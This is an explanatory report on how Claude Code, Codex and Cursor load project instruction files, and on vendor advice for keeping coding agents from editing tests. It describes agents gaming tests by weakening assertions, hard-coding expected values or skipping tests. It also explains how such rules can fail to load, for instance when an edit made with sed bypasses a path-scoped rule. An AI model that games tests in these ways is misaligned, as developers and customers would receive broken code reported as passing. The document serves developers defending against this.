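# Project instruction files and vendor guidance as behavioral controls for coding agents

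## What instruction files are and why developers use them to protect tests

A project instruction file is a text file of standing instructions for a coding agent. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, so it can carry out programming tasks. Developers keep the instruction file in the repository, the folder that holds a project's code and history, and the agent's software loads it when a session begins. Well-known examples are CLAUDE.md, for Anthropic's Claude Code; the rule files of the code editor Cursor; and AGENTS.md, a format that many competing agents share.

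*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) calls instruction files "agent context files" and describes them as the counterpart for agents of the README that introduces a project to human readers. The earlier surveys it summarizes found mostly practical content in these files. In an analysis of 2,300 files from 1,925 repositories, implementation details (69.9%), architecture (67.7%) and build and run commands (62.3%) appeared far more often than security (14.5%). In a sample of 300 popular repositories, 249 included commands for running the tests, while guidance on test strategy or coverage was much rarer.

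Developers can also write prohibitions into these files, such as "do not modify the tests". Tests are small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should. They are the main evidence that much of the code agents write is correct, but an agent with permission to edit files can usually edit the tests too.

### What a coding agent does in one turn

The model only produces text. A program called the harness assembles the model's input and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI (OpenAI's terminal agent) are harnesses.

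*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens inside one turn of such a system. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls. The turn ends when the model returns a final message.

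Suppose a user types "fix the failing tests". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a likely sequence: run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The tool that edits the source code can also edit the tests, unless someone has configured the harness to prevent it. The model receives the result of the last test run as a few more lines of text.

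The model retains nothing between queries. Bolin explains that Codex's requests are stateless, so the harness resends the whole conversation with each one. The conversation must fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. When it approaches that limit, the harness replaces it with a summary. Anthropic warns that this step, called compaction, may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. A new session starts without the old conversation.

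So a developer who typed "leave the tests alone" on Monday must type it again on Tuesday, unless the harness loads the sentence from somewhere. The instruction file is that somewhere. Claude Code's "auto memory", a set of notes that the model saves as it works, gets around the same problem in the same way, as text on disk that the harness reads back in. (When exactly each harness loads which file varies a good deal.)

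### Advisory text and enforced restrictions

Most of the text about how the agent should behave comes from three sources. The vendor usually writes the system prompt, which comes before the conversation and sets the model's general behavior. The user's message states the task. The instruction file contains the instructions that the project's developers want followed in every task. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* specifies that the content of CLAUDE.md reaches the model as a user message after the system prompt. According to Bolin, Codex also gives the standing "user instructions" it gathers the role "user", which ranks below "system" and "developer" in the order of priority for OpenAI's models. The model also reads source code, error messages and the output of every command so far, so a one-line rule may make up a very small part of what it reads.

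A developer can influence an edit at two points in the loop. Text in the context window is advisory and acts before the model produces its request, by changing what the model is likely to request. A restriction in the harness or the operating system is enforced between the request and its execution, whatever the model has requested.

Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md in its documentation as "context, not enforced configuration", and does not guarantee that the model will follow it strictly, especially when instructions are vague or conflict with one another. For developers who need to block an action regardless of what the model decides, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before a file edit, and that can stop the action. Settings that deny access to particular tools, commands or file paths also apply regardless of the model's decision.

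The word "enforce" in Cursor's *Rules* can mislead. An administrator who selects "Enforce this rule" prevents team members from switching the rule off, so its text keeps reaching the model when it applies, but this does not guarantee that the model follows it. Cursor adds that AI guidance should not be a team's only security control.

The instruction "do not modify the tests" in CLAUDE.md may make the model less likely to request an edit to a test file, while a hook that rejects edits to the test folder makes such a request fail. But somebody has to write the hook, it blocks only the ways of editing the file that it checks for, and it also blocks edits to tests that the developer would have wanted. An instruction takes less work to write and can include exceptions, which partly explains why developers use one.

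### A failing test for a price function

A shop's code contains a function that should take a percentage off a price, and a test for it:

```python
def discounted_price(price, percent):
    return price - percent

def test_discounted_price():
    assert discounted_price(200, 10) == 180
```

Ten percent off 200 is 180, but the function subtracts 10 and returns 190, so the test fails. An agent asked to make the test pass can do so in at least three ways.

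- It can fix the function, so that the last line reads `return price * (100 - percent) / 100`.
- It can weaken the assertion, the line that states what the test expects, to `assert discounted_price(200, 10) < 200`. The wrong answer, 190, now passes.
- It can hard-code the expected value by adding a special case to the function: if the price is 200 and the percentage is 10, return 180.

The test runner reports success in each case, but only the repaired function is useful to the shop. With either of the other changes, the code would charge a customer 30 dollars instead of 40 for a 50-dollar item at 20% off. A hidden test, one the agent has never seen, would expose this error if it checked those numbers.

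Weakening the assertion and hard-coding the answer are both forms of test tampering, which means making tests pass by editing, deleting, skipping or special-casing them instead of doing the task. The rule "do not modify the tests" only partly fits this problem. Read literally, it forbids weakening the assertion but allows hard-coding the answer, since that changes only the function. It also forbids legitimate repairs. If the developer had mistyped the expected value as 108, the agent should correct the test, or at least tell the developer about the mistake.

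A model might tamper with tests partly because of how it was trained. AI companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a programming task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the outputs that led to high scores more likely. Tests are a convenient way to score attempts because they run without human help. But if the score is 1 when all tests pass and 0 otherwise, the repaired function, the weakened assertion and the special case all score 1. This may not matter much on easy tasks, since honest repairs often succeed. But when the model cannot yet solve a task, a shortcut may be the only kind of attempt that scores above 0, and training then makes the model more likely to take it again.

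Trainers can close some of these gaps. If they restore the original test files before scoring, weakening an assertion doesn't raise the score, and hidden tests catch many solutions that special-case the visible ones. Where a gap remains, the tendency to exploit it can carry over into a developer's repository, even though the model earns no reward there. The instruction file then has to counteract a tendency the model learned in training.

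### Why the rule goes into a file

A developer who watches every step hardly needs a written rule about tests, because they can refuse the edit when it comes up. Fewer developers now work that way. *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (Sharma, 2026) links the spread of the files to tasks that run for hours or days with nobody reviewing each step, where projects write their rules down beforehand because developers cannot correct the agent along the way. Default tool settings have also moved in this direction. Claude Code's "Manual" mode asks the user before each file edit, but from version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start by default in "Auto" mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking. A developer in Auto mode may first see a weakened assertion among the many edits in the finished change, or may miss it.

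Anthropic suggests that developers add to CLAUDE.md whatever they would otherwise have to explain again, for instance after the model makes the same mistake a second time. This advice fits test protection well.

Developers also have some direct experience of the files working. In September 2026 the Linux developer Sasha Levin proposed an AGENTS.md for the kernel, as reported in Phoronix's *Linux Kernel Developers Consider Adding AGENTS.md To Help Guide AI/LLM Agents*. Without the file, one agent had added a "Signed-off-by" tag, which only a person may give, and another had left out any attribution. With the file, both agents followed the kernel's conventions. The kernel has since adopted an AGENTS.md, according to Sharma. This was an informal trial of two agents, run by the person proposing the change. A sign-off convention is also easy to obey, because nothing in the task gives an agent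 a reason to break it, whereas a test that keeps failing gives an agent a reason to change the tests.

### From .cursorrules to AGENTS.md

The first instruction file formats were each specific to one product. Cursor used a .cursorrules file in a project's root folder, but by September 2025 it had marked that file as legacy in favor of .cursor/rules, a folder of separate rule files. GitHub Copilot had its own file. The earliest instruction file Sharma found in the history of the 100 most-starred GitHub repositories was a Copilot file that Microsoft's VS Code project added in November 2024. Claude Code introduced CLAUDE.md in 2025. A project whose contributors used several agents therefore needed several files with much the same content.

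OpenAI released AGENTS.md in August 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), the file began as an internal solution to give Codex a predictable place to find a project's conventions, build steps and testing requirements. The format's website, *AGENTS.md*, credits a wider collaboration that included Cursor, Google's Jules, Amp and Factory, and presents the neutral name as a deliberate alternative to another proprietary file. The format has no required fields, so developers can write ordinary Markdown under any headings they like.

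OpenAI no longer owns AGENTS.md. On December 9, 2025, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over stewardship of the format. AGENTS.md was one of three founding contributions. The other founding contributors were Anthropic and Block, the payments company (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* still listed AGENTS.md in October 2026.

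Anthropic helped found the organization that stewards AGENTS.md but was slow to support the format. In June 2026, its documentation still stated that Claude Code read CLAUDE.md and not AGENTS.md, although users had asked for the change. In *Feature Request*, DylanLIiii complained that CLAUDE.md felt too specific to one tool. Claude Code added support in version 2.1.277 on September 18, 2026, according to suwa_nobu's *Claude Code が AGENTS.md を読むようになった。ただし1回目のセッションでは読まれない*, which takes the date from the product's changelog. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if a project has no CLAUDE.md. Cursor reads both files, according to its help page *Rules*.

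Sharma has the most recent adoption figures. On November 27, 2026, GitHub's code search returned 1.4 million AGENTS.md files in public repositories, excluding forks and archived projects, compared with roughly 20,000 in August 2025. About 719,000 repositories had one at the top level. The search also found 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files, and slightly more repositories had a top-level CLAUDE.md than a top-level AGENTS.md. Many of these repositories are small personal projects, but 52 of the 100 most-starred repositories had an instruction file of some kind, up from 47 two months earlier. OpenAI, however, deleted the top-level AGENTS.md from its own Codex repository at the end of September 2026.

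Agents also write some of the rules. Of the 2,573 commits (saved changes) to instruction files in those 52 projects, Sharma could attribute 393 to an AI, and he treats this as a lower bound because many people do not declare AI help. In a repository without further protection, an agent can therefore edit both the tests and the line that protects them.

The instruction not to modify tests usually appears alongside others. The sample file on the AGENTS.md website includes the instruction "Fix any test or type errors until the whole suite is green", and another to add or update tests for any code the agent changes. The sample in JetBrains' *AI Assistant 2026.1 Help* (2026) includes a rule against changing a folder of generated files and, a few lines later, lists "All tests pass" as part of the definition of finished work. An agent that reads such a file has a strong reason to get the tests to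 pass, and permission to edit some of them. If a developer adds "do not modify the tests", how much more often does the agent leave them alone? When it does, does it fix the function or hard-code the answer?

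## How Claude Code, Codex and Cursor load instruction files

A rule about tests can influence an edit only if its text is in the context window when the model generates that edit. Committing the rule to the repository doesn't guarantee this. Whether the harness loads a file depends on the file's name, its folder, the working directory (where the developer starts the agent) and sometimes which files the agent has already opened.

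The vendors often revise these details. The documentation is current to November 2026 for Claude Code, May and June 2026 for Codex, and August 2026 for Cursor.

### Claude Code

Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md files from four scopes, starting with the broadest. Anthropic gave these locations on September 21, 2026:

- The managed file applies to everyone who uses a machine. An organization's IT department installs it, on Linux at `/etc/claude-code/CLAUDE.md`.
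- The user file, `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`, applies to all of one developer's projects.
- The project file is `CLAUDE.md` in the project folder, or in a `.claude` folder inside it. The team shares it through version control.
- The local file, `CLAUDE.local.md`, holds one developer's private notes on one project.

At launch, Claude Code looks for project and local files in the working directory and every directory above it. Starting it in `shop/api/` therefore loads both `shop/CLAUDE.md` and `shop/api/CLAUDE.md`. According to Anthropic's documentation of November 24, 2026, Claude Code joins the files from the top of the file system down to the working directory, placing each local file after the project file in the same directory. The search continues above the repository, so a forgotten `CLAUDE.md` there loads too.

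No file in this sequence overrides another. If one contains "never edit tests" and another contains "update the tests when behavior changes", the model receives both, and Anthropic warns that it may pick one arbitrarily. In September, Anthropic's page still described a project's rules as having "higher priority" than a user's personal rules because they load later. By November, Anthropic had changed the page to say that neither set overrides the other and that the model may follow either.

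Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md file in a folder below the working directory when the agent first reads, writes or edits another file in that folder, rather than at launch. Viewing a single file with a shell command such as `cat` or `head` also counts as reading it. In September the documentation listed reading as the only trigger.

Developers can also split their instructions into separate files in `.claude/rules/`. A rule file loads at launch unless it begins with a `paths` field, which makes it a path-scoped rule. This one would load only when the agent works with a file under `tests/`:

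```markdown
---
paths:
  - "tests/**/*"
---

Never edit files under tests/.
```

A mistake in this header can make a rule load in every session or never load. If Claude Code can't parse the header, it loads the rule in every session, as though the `paths` field were missing. It also ignores any field other than `paths`, so a rule copied from Cursor, which calls the equivalent field `globs`, would load in every session too. A malformed pattern matches nothing, so a rule with no other pattern never loads.

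A CLAUDE.md file can import other files. The line `@docs/testing.md` inserts that file's text, and the imported file can import others, up to a depth of four. Imports help with organization but save no space in the context window, since the imported text loads along with the file that names it. Claude Code treats a path in backticks as a mention and doesn't import the file. When a project file imports something from outside the working directory, Claude Code shows the developer a one-time approval prompt. If the developer declines, the import stays off and the prompt doesn't appear again, so two people on the same team can work with different rules.

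#### Size and compaction

Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per CLAUDE.md because the model follows instructions in longer files less reliably, but Claude Code loads files of up to 4 MiB in full at launch and skips larger ones. Files loaded after launch have had a lower limit since version 2.1.309. The limit is 40,000 characters in a session with a 200,000-token context window, and 150,000 or 200,000 characters with a million-token window, depending on the model. If a file exceeds the limit, the model receives only the beginning and a note with an instruction to read the rest.

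Claude Code sends the text of CLAUDE.md as a user message, which affects its priority when instructions conflict. Developers can add a rule to the system prompt with `--append-system-prompt`, but they have to pass this option at launch, so Anthropic considers it better suited to scripts than to interactive work.

After each compaction, Claude Code re-reads the project's root CLAUDE.md from disk and puts it back into the context. Path-scoped rules and CLAUDE.md files in subfolders are part of the message history, so compaction summarizes them away with everything else, according to Anthropic's documentation of November 15, 2026. Claude Code reloads them when it next touches a matching file. If a rule must persist, Anthropic advises removing its `paths` field or moving it to the root CLAUDE.md.

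The harness also re-reads the most recently modified files that the agent has read or edited, up to a limit of five. Anthropic doesn't specify whether this triggers path-scoped rules. If re-reading doesn't trigger them, a test file's content could return to the context without the rule that protects it.

Agents can also delegate work to subagents, which have their own context windows. Some subagents start without the project's instructions, so the subagent making an edit may lack a rule that the main agent has in its context.

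#### When Claude Code reads AGENTS.md

By default, Claude Code doesn't read AGENTS.md if there is a CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or any directory above it. The user-level and managed CLAUDE.md files don't count.

The condition about local files is easy to trigger by accident. If a team keeps its test rule in AGENTS.md and one developer creates a CLAUDE.local.md to note the address of a test server, Claude Code stops reading AGENTS.md for that developer, and their sessions no longer include the test rule. They can prevent this by using the "Project instructions" setting to make the harness read both kinds of file, or by importing AGENTS.md from a CLAUDE.md. In some cases, the first session after an upgrade from an older version also runs without AGENTS.md, which suwa_nobu mentions in the title of an article about the feature.

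Sarajčić (2026), in *I don't want AGENTS.md*, takes this complexity as evidence that a common filename doesn't standardize how tools interpret the file. He also objects to giving every agent in a repository the same instructions, because agents that plan, write code or review it have different jobs, and a rule that suits one can hamper another. The rule "never edit files under tests/" illustrates this, since an agent whose task is to write tests can't follow it. Sarajčić writes for Kogen, a tool that gives each role its own instructions, so he has a stake in the argument.

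### Codex

Codex assembles its instructions once, at the start of a run or terminal session. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, as of May 26, 2026, describes the procedure:

1. In its own settings folder, usually `~/.codex`, Codex takes `AGENTS.override.md` if that file exists and has content, and otherwise `AGENTS.md`.
2. It finds the project root, which is usually the top folder of the Git repository. If there is no project root, it checks only the working directory.
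3. It goes from the project root down to the working directory. In each folder it looks for `AGENTS.override.md`, then `AGENTS.md`, then any other filenames the developer has configured, and takes at most one file.
4. It joins the texts in that order, separated by blank lines, and stops when their combined size reaches a limit, which is 32 KiB by default.

Codex never loads instruction files from below the working directory, whereas Claude Code adds a subfolder's file when the agent opens something there. Codex also ignores CLAUDE.md unless the developer adds that name to its list of alternative filenames.

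OpenAI uses "override" for two different mechanisms. A file nearer the working directory overrides earlier ones only because its text comes later in the prompt. The earlier text is still there, and the model has to resolve any conflict. `AGENTS.override.md` instead replaces the ordinary `AGENTS.md` in the same folder. A developer who temporarily adds one at the root removes the whole root `AGENTS.md` from the context, including any rule about tests. Claude Code doesn't read override files, so it could still load the ordinary file in the same repository.

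Codex is open source, and its code matches this description. In the loader change *read all AGENTS.md up to git root (#2532)*, Codex subtracts the length of each file it adds from a byte limit and joins the pieces with blank lines. If a developer sets the limit to zero, Codex doesn't look for project files. A test in *Honor project_root_markers when discovering AGENTS.md (#12639)* checks that the root file's text comes before a nested file's. The same change makes the search use the setting for what marks the project root, so the root need not be the top of the Git repository.

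As of June 3, 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* states that Codex inserts the instructions with the role "user" near the top of the conversation, before the developer's request. According to the guide, each file becomes a separate message under a heading that names its folder, but the loader code joins the project files into one text. A heading could help the model identify which part of the repository a rule covers, though it should make little difference for a rule that names `tests/` itself.

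OpenAI describes compaction less specifically than Anthropic does. The *Codex Manual*, as of June 6, 2026, says only that compaction discards less relevant details. Neither the AGENTS.md guide nor the prompting guide's section on compaction says whether the instruction files survive word for word. Codex rebuilds its instructions for every new session, so a developer who wants to be sure can start a new one.

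### Cursor

Cursor reads instructions from four sources. Administrators write team rules in an online dashboard, and each developer can write user rules in Cursor's settings. The repository holds project rules in `.cursor/rules` and an AGENTS.md file, which has no header.

A project rule's header determines when it reaches the model. Cursor's documentation of August 14, 2026 describes four modes:

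| Mode | Header | When the text reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always | `alwaysApply: true` | In every chat session |
| By file | `globs` contains a file pattern | When a matching file is in the context |
| By the model's judgment | `description` only | When the model finds the description relevant |
| Manual | None of these | When the user mentions the rule by name |

The always-on mode overrides the others, so Cursor ignores any file pattern in the header of a rule with `alwaysApply: true`. In the judgment mode, the model initially sees only the description and has to request the rest. This mode is poorly suited to prohibitions because the model whose edits the rule should restrict also decides whether to read it. Cursor's sample always-on rule includes "Never modify generated files in the `dist/` or `build/` directories", although a file pattern could have limited that instruction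 to those folders.

Cursor puts the rules that apply at the start of the model's context. It merges them all, and when they conflict, team rules take precedence over project rules, which take precedence over user rules. The broadest source therefore takes precedence, whereas in Codex the file nearest the working directory is supposed to. For AGENTS.md, however, Cursor combines a subfolder's file with those of its parent folders and gives precedence to the more specific instructions. A subfolder's AGENTS.md applies automatically when the agent works with files in that folder or below it. In September 2025, Cursor supported AGENTS.md only in the project root.

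A file's extension can also keep a rule from loading. In March 2026, Cursor accepted project rules with either the `.md` or the `.mdc` extension. By August, it ignored `.md` files in `.cursor/rules`. If a team wrote its test rule in `testing.md` in the spring, that rule may have stopped loading by the summer even if the team changed nothing. No rules affect Cursor Tab, the editor's autocomplete feature.

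Cursor recommends keeping rules under 500 lines but states no hard limit. Its page on rules doesn't cover compaction.

### The three tools compared

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads at the start | Managed and user files; project and local files from the working directory and above; rules without `paths`; AGENTS.md if there is no project or local CLAUDE.md | Global file; one file per folder from the project root to the working directory | User rules; team rules without a file pattern; always-on project rules; root AGENTS.md |
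| Loads later | CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md in subfolders; path-scoped rules | Nothing | Rules with a file pattern; rules that the model or user selects; AGENTS.md in subfolders |
| Size limit | 4 MiB per file at launch; 40,000 to 200,000 characters for files that load later | 32 KiB for the combined project files, by default | None stated |
| Position | User message after the system prompt | User-role text before the developer's request | Start of the model's context |
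| After compaction | Root CLAUDE.md reloads from disk; subfolder files and path-scoped rules wait for their next trigger | Not specified | Not specified |

### Three places for a rule about tests

Suppose the price function from the shop example is in `pricing.py` and its test is in `tests/test_pricing.py`. The developer starts the agent in the root folder, `shop/`, and asks it to make the failing test pass. The team has written down the rule "never edit files under tests/", and could have put it in any of three places.

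| Place | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root instruction file | Present from the start | Present from the start | Present from the start |
| Instruction file inside `tests/` | Absent until the agent reads, writes or edits another file there | Absent for the whole session | Absent until the agent works with a file there |
| Path-scoped rule for `tests/` | Absent until the agent reads, writes or edits a matching file | AGENTS.md has no such feature | Absent until a matching file is in the context |

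The root file is `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code and `AGENTS.md` for Codex and Cursor. In Cursor, an always-on rule works equally well. If a rule is in the root file, the model receives it before requesting its first tool call.

If the rule is inside `tests/`, the outcome in Claude Code depends on what the agent does first. It will probably run the tests. The output includes the failing line, `assert discounted_price(200, 10) == 180`, the name of the test file and the actual result, 190. The model now has enough information to make the test pass by changing 180 to 190, but the rule has probably not loaded, because running the tests isn't the same as reading a file in the folder.

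If the agent next opens the test file to see what the test expects, the rule loads in time. This is probably the usual sequence, and it is a fair argument for path-scoped rules, which keep irrelevant text out of sessions that never touch the tests.

But the agent could instead replace 180 with 190 using a shell command such as `sed -i`, which changes a file without displaying it. This probably doesn't count as a read, in which case the rule would never load. Or the agent could create a new file, `tests/conftest.py`, which the test program pytest runs automatically and which can cause tests to be skipped. Creating that file triggers the rule, but only after the model has decided to write it, and the model might or might not then undo the change.

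Claude Code loads an AGENTS.md file inside `tests/` only when the agent opens a file there with Claude Code's own Read tool. The folder must also have no CLAUDE.md of its own, and Claude Code must be reading AGENTS.md files in the first place.

In Codex, the rule inside `tests/` has no effect on a session that starts in `shop/`, unless the model happens to open that AGENTS.md as an ordinary file. OpenAI's manual advises developers to put local rules in subfolders and says that the file closer to the current directory takes precedence. "Current directory" means the one where the session started, but a developer could easily think it means the folder of the file the agent is editing and expect the rule to apply.

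Cursor's behavior is closer to Claude Code's. A path-scoped rule attaches once a matching file is in the context, and Cursor's documentation doesn't indicate that a few lines of a test in a command's output would be enough to attach it.

Claude Code can also lose a path-scoped rule during a long session. Suppose it reads the test file early on, loads the rule, and then keeps failing to repair the function until compaction removes the rule's original text. The summary may still include the failing assertion, and after the failed repairs the agent has more reason to change the test. If it then edits the test with a shell command, it does so without the rule in context.

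The root file is therefore the better place for this rule, although it adds one line to every session. A prohibition has to be loaded before the model starts working on tests. A path-scoped rule suits advice on how to write a good test, because the model needs that advice only once it has started.

### A root file that leaves too little room

Codex's size limit can remove a rule even when its file is in the right place. For example, a developer might start Codex in `tests/` to load both a 30 KiB AGENTS.md at the repository root and a 4 KiB AGENTS.md in `tests/`. Together the files are 34 KiB, 2 KiB over the default limit.

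Codex adds the root file first, which uses 30,720 bytes of the 32,768-byte limit. That leaves 2,048 bytes for the 4,096-byte nested file, so only its first half loads. If "never edit files under tests/" is the last line of the nested file, the agent starts work in the protected folder without that rule. If the root file alone had reached the limit, none of the nested file would have loaded.

The nested file comes last, so OpenAI expects it to take precedence, but Codex also cuts it first for the same reason.

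OpenAI suggests raising the limit or splitting the instructions across nested folders. Its example doubles the limit to 65,536 bytes in a developer's personal configuration, so a colleague with the default setting would still get the shorter text. Splitting helps only if it moves some text into folders that aren't on the path from the root to the working directory, since all the files on that path count toward the limit.

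The *AGENTS.md Reference* from anywhere-agents describes instruction files that had grown to 74.6 KB in one repository and 66.0 KB in another. Codex reviews that used the default size limit were missing several sections of these files, including the one on Git safety. Claude Code would have loaded a file of that size in full at launch, so a developer who tested the rules only in Claude Code would not have noticed the problem.

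### Checking which files have loaded

In Claude Code, the most direct way to check which instruction files loaded at launch is to run `/context all`, which lists them under "Memory files". The `/memory` command also lists instruction files and lets the developer open them, but it includes standard locations where no file exists yet, so an entry there doesn't prove that a file loaded. When Claude Code uses AGENTS.md in place of CLAUDE.md, an interactive session displays a line with the path to AGENTS.md.

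Instruction files in subfolders don't appear under "Memory files" because they don't load at launch. The terminal prints a "Loaded" line when one loads. Anthropic recommends testing a new `tests/CLAUDE.md` by creating it from the shell and then asking the agent to read another file in that folder.

A developer can keep a permanent record by setting up the InstructionsLoaded hook to log which instruction files load, when, and why. This would be the best way to investigate a test edit afterward, because the log would show whether the rule had loaded before the edit. According to Anthropic, the session transcript on disk can also contain the instruction files that Claude Code sent to the model.

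For Codex, OpenAI suggests asking the agent directly:

```bash
codex --ask-for-approval never "List the instruction sources you loaded."
```

If the developer runs this from a nested folder, the answer should give the global file first, then the root file, then the nested one. However, the model's answer may be wrong. The model could also open a file from disk to answer, which would hide that part of the file was missing from its instructions. OpenAI refers developers to the session log, normally `~/.codex/log/codex-tui.log`, if they need to audit what loaded.

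Cursor displays all rules and their status in the Rules section of its "Customize" panel. If a rule doesn't seem to apply, Cursor advises first checking its mode, then checking that a judgment-based rule has a description or that a file-based rule's pattern matches the files in question. A rule's status in the panel doesn't confirm that a file-based rule has reached the model in the current conversation. In September 2025, Cursor's documentation mentioned a list of active rules in the agent's sidebar, which would show this more directly, but the August 2026 page no longer mentions it.

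## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor advise about tests

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all recommend giving a coding agent tests that it can run. They differ on whether to forbid the agent from editing those tests and on where to put the prohibition. A prohibition in a prompt covers one task, while one in an instruction file covers every task in the project. A vendor could also put it in its own system prompt, where it would cover everyone who uses the product.

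In 2026, the three vendors' guidance on prompts, instruction files and system prompts included an order not to edit existing tests in these places:

| Vendor | Prompts | Instruction files | Its own system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Quotes no such rule |
| Cursor | Yes | Not in its sample rules | Quotes no such rule |
| OpenAI | No | No, but it recommends "do-not rules" in general | Not in the starter prompt it publishes |

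### The ban in the test-first workflow

The order comes from advice on test-driven development (TDD), in which a programmer writes the tests first, sees them fail, and then writes code until they pass. In February 2025, Catherine Wu of Anthropic said that the company's staff often had Claude work this way, in a remark that Willison (2025) recorded. A post from later that year, Anthropic's *Claude Code*, sets out the method in five steps:

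1. Ask Claude to write tests from pairs of inputs and expected outputs. Mention TDD, so that it doesn't write mock versions of features that don't exist yet.
2. Tell it to run the tests and confirm that they fail, without writing any of the feature.
3. Ask it to commit the tests once you are satisfied with them.
4. Ask it to write code that passes the tests, "instructing it not to modify the tests", and to keep going until they all pass.
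5. Ask it to commit the code once you are satisfied with that too.

The ban comes only at step four because the agent has to write tests at step one. It applies only to one phase of one task. If a developer copies the sentence into CLAUDE.md, it will also be in the context when they start the next feature and want new tests.

The steps before the ban also matter. A new test that passes before the feature exists probably doesn't check the feature. Once the tests are in their own commit, any later edit to them shows up as a change to an existing file. If the agent writes the tests and the code in one batch, the developer can't tell whether it fitted the tests to the code.

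Cursor's *Best practices for coding with agents* (Robinson, 2026) recommends the same five-step workflow, with the ban on modifying tests again at step four. Much of the wording is identical, including the phrase "instructing it not to modify the tests", so one text probably derives from the other. The two vendors' agreement is therefore weaker support for the advice than two independent recommendations would be. Neither text includes a figure for how often agents obey the ban.

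By September 2026 Cursor also had a course page, *Developing features*, with sample prompts. In the first, the developer asks for tests of a `discountCode()` function and ends with "Do NOT write the function yet." In the second, the developer asks the agent to make those tests pass and ends with "Do NOT modify the tests." Cursor says that committing the tests between the two prompts "locks in your requirements for the agent to build against". The commit lets the developer see and undo edits to the tests, but it doesn't prevent the agent from making them.

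Anthropic suggests two further precautions in its 2025 post. During step four, the developer can have independent subagents check that the code isn't "overfitting to the tests", meaning that it works only for the tested inputs. The developer can also have one Claude session write the tests and another write the code. If the second session starts with only the test file, it has to work from what the tests specify, without the first session's unstated assumptions, but it can edit the file just as easily.

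### Whether Anthropic still recommends the ban

Anthropic has since rewritten its main page on Claude Code practices, which no longer has a section on the five-step workflow. The version of August 24, 2026 centers on a broader principle, "Give Claude a check it can run". Anthropic says Claude stops when the work looks done, and without a check the developer has to find every mistake. The check can be a test suite, a build, a linter (a program that flags suspect code) or a screenshot comparison. Anthropic also advises developers to ask for evidence, such as the test output, instead of accepting a claim of success. It still suggests splitting tests and code between two sessions.

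The example prompts in Anthropic's *Best Practices for Claude Code* address test tampering only indirectly. A third-party copy of the page from March 2026 includes "write a failing test that reproduces the issue, then fix it" and, for a broken build, "address the root cause, don't suppress the error". Neither prompt includes an instruction to leave existing tests alone.

For tasks that span several context windows, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, as of November 21, 2026, still recommends having Claude write the tests before starting work and then reminding it that "It is unacceptable to remove or edit tests", because doing so could lead to missing or buggy functionality. The October 2025 version, written for the Claude 4 models, had the same sentence, and Anthropic has kept it as newer models have come out. A sample progress file in the guide repeats part of the warning as a note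 to the next session.

As of August 27, 2026, Anthropic's online course for developers has the most complete version of this advice. It says that to fix a bug, the developer should first ask Claude to reproduce it as a test, confirm that the test fails for the expected reason, and commit the test. The developer should then ask Claude to make the test pass without editing it, and use a hook to enforce the restriction. Anthropic's reason is that the agent shouldn't be able to loosen a test of its own work. A developer without a hook can instead review the edits and reject any that change a test.

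When a test that the agent couldn't rewrite passes, it proves that the reported input now gives the right answer. The course calls such a test "proof the bug is gone", which is an overstatement because an agent can hard-code the one result the test expects.

Other Anthropic pages leave open whether Claude may change the tests. The first use case in Anthropic's *Claude Code* (2026), a help page from April 15, is a failing test. The sample prompt includes "figure out why and fix them", where "them" grammatically refers to the tests. The page describes Claude tracing the code, proposing an edit and waiting for approval, so a developer who follows it would see a weakened assertion before approving it. In Auto mode, however, Claude may not wait for approval.

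An Anthropic recipe from May 2026 also doesn't mention protecting tests, but it is safer because the developer decides whether to change the code or the test. The developer reports an error from `npm test`, asks for several possible fixes, and then names the file to change and the fix to apply.

### Bans in instruction files

Of the three vendors, only Anthropic supplies a ready-made rule about editing tests that users can put in an instruction file. The course page has a sample block for CLAUDE.md that lists the build, test and lint commands. Anthropic writes "all green; never skip or delete a failing test" next to the test command and ends the block with "If a test fails, fix the code, not the test."

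These two sentences cover more than the five-step workflow does. They include skipping a test, which an agent can do with a marker or a setting and might not count as modifying it. "Fix the code, not the test" also covers what to do when a test fails, which a prohibition alone does not. But unlike the instruction at step four, this text loads in every session, including those where the developer wants the tests to change.

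Robinson's sample rules for Cursor include the command for running tests and a preference for running single test files, which is faster, but no ban on editing tests. The omission fits his advice to limit rules to commands, patterns and pointers to good examples in the code, and to leave out instructions for rare cases. Cursor therefore puts the ban in the prompt, so the developer has to remember to include it each time.

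OpenAI differs on where lasting rules belong. Its *Best practices*, as of May 26, 2026, lists overloading a prompt with durable rules as a common mistake and advises moving them into AGENTS.md or a skill (a package of instructions that the agent loads when a task calls for it). It says a good AGENTS.md covers "Constraints and do-not rules" and what counts as finished work. OpenAI therefore tells developers where to put a ban on test edits but doesn't provide one. Its list of ways Codex can make its work more reliable begins with "Writing or updating tests for the change", which invites edits to existing tests.

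At least one independent blog attributes a stricter rule to OpenAI: "Never modify existing tests unless explicitly asked". Neither OpenAI's best-practices page nor its published starter prompt for Codex models contains that sentence.

### What the vendors' own system prompts contain

OpenAI publishes a starter prompt for developers who run Codex models in their own harness. It began as the default prompt for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so it is probably close to text that OpenAI has shipped. The June 3, 2026 version doesn't forbid editing or deleting existing tests.

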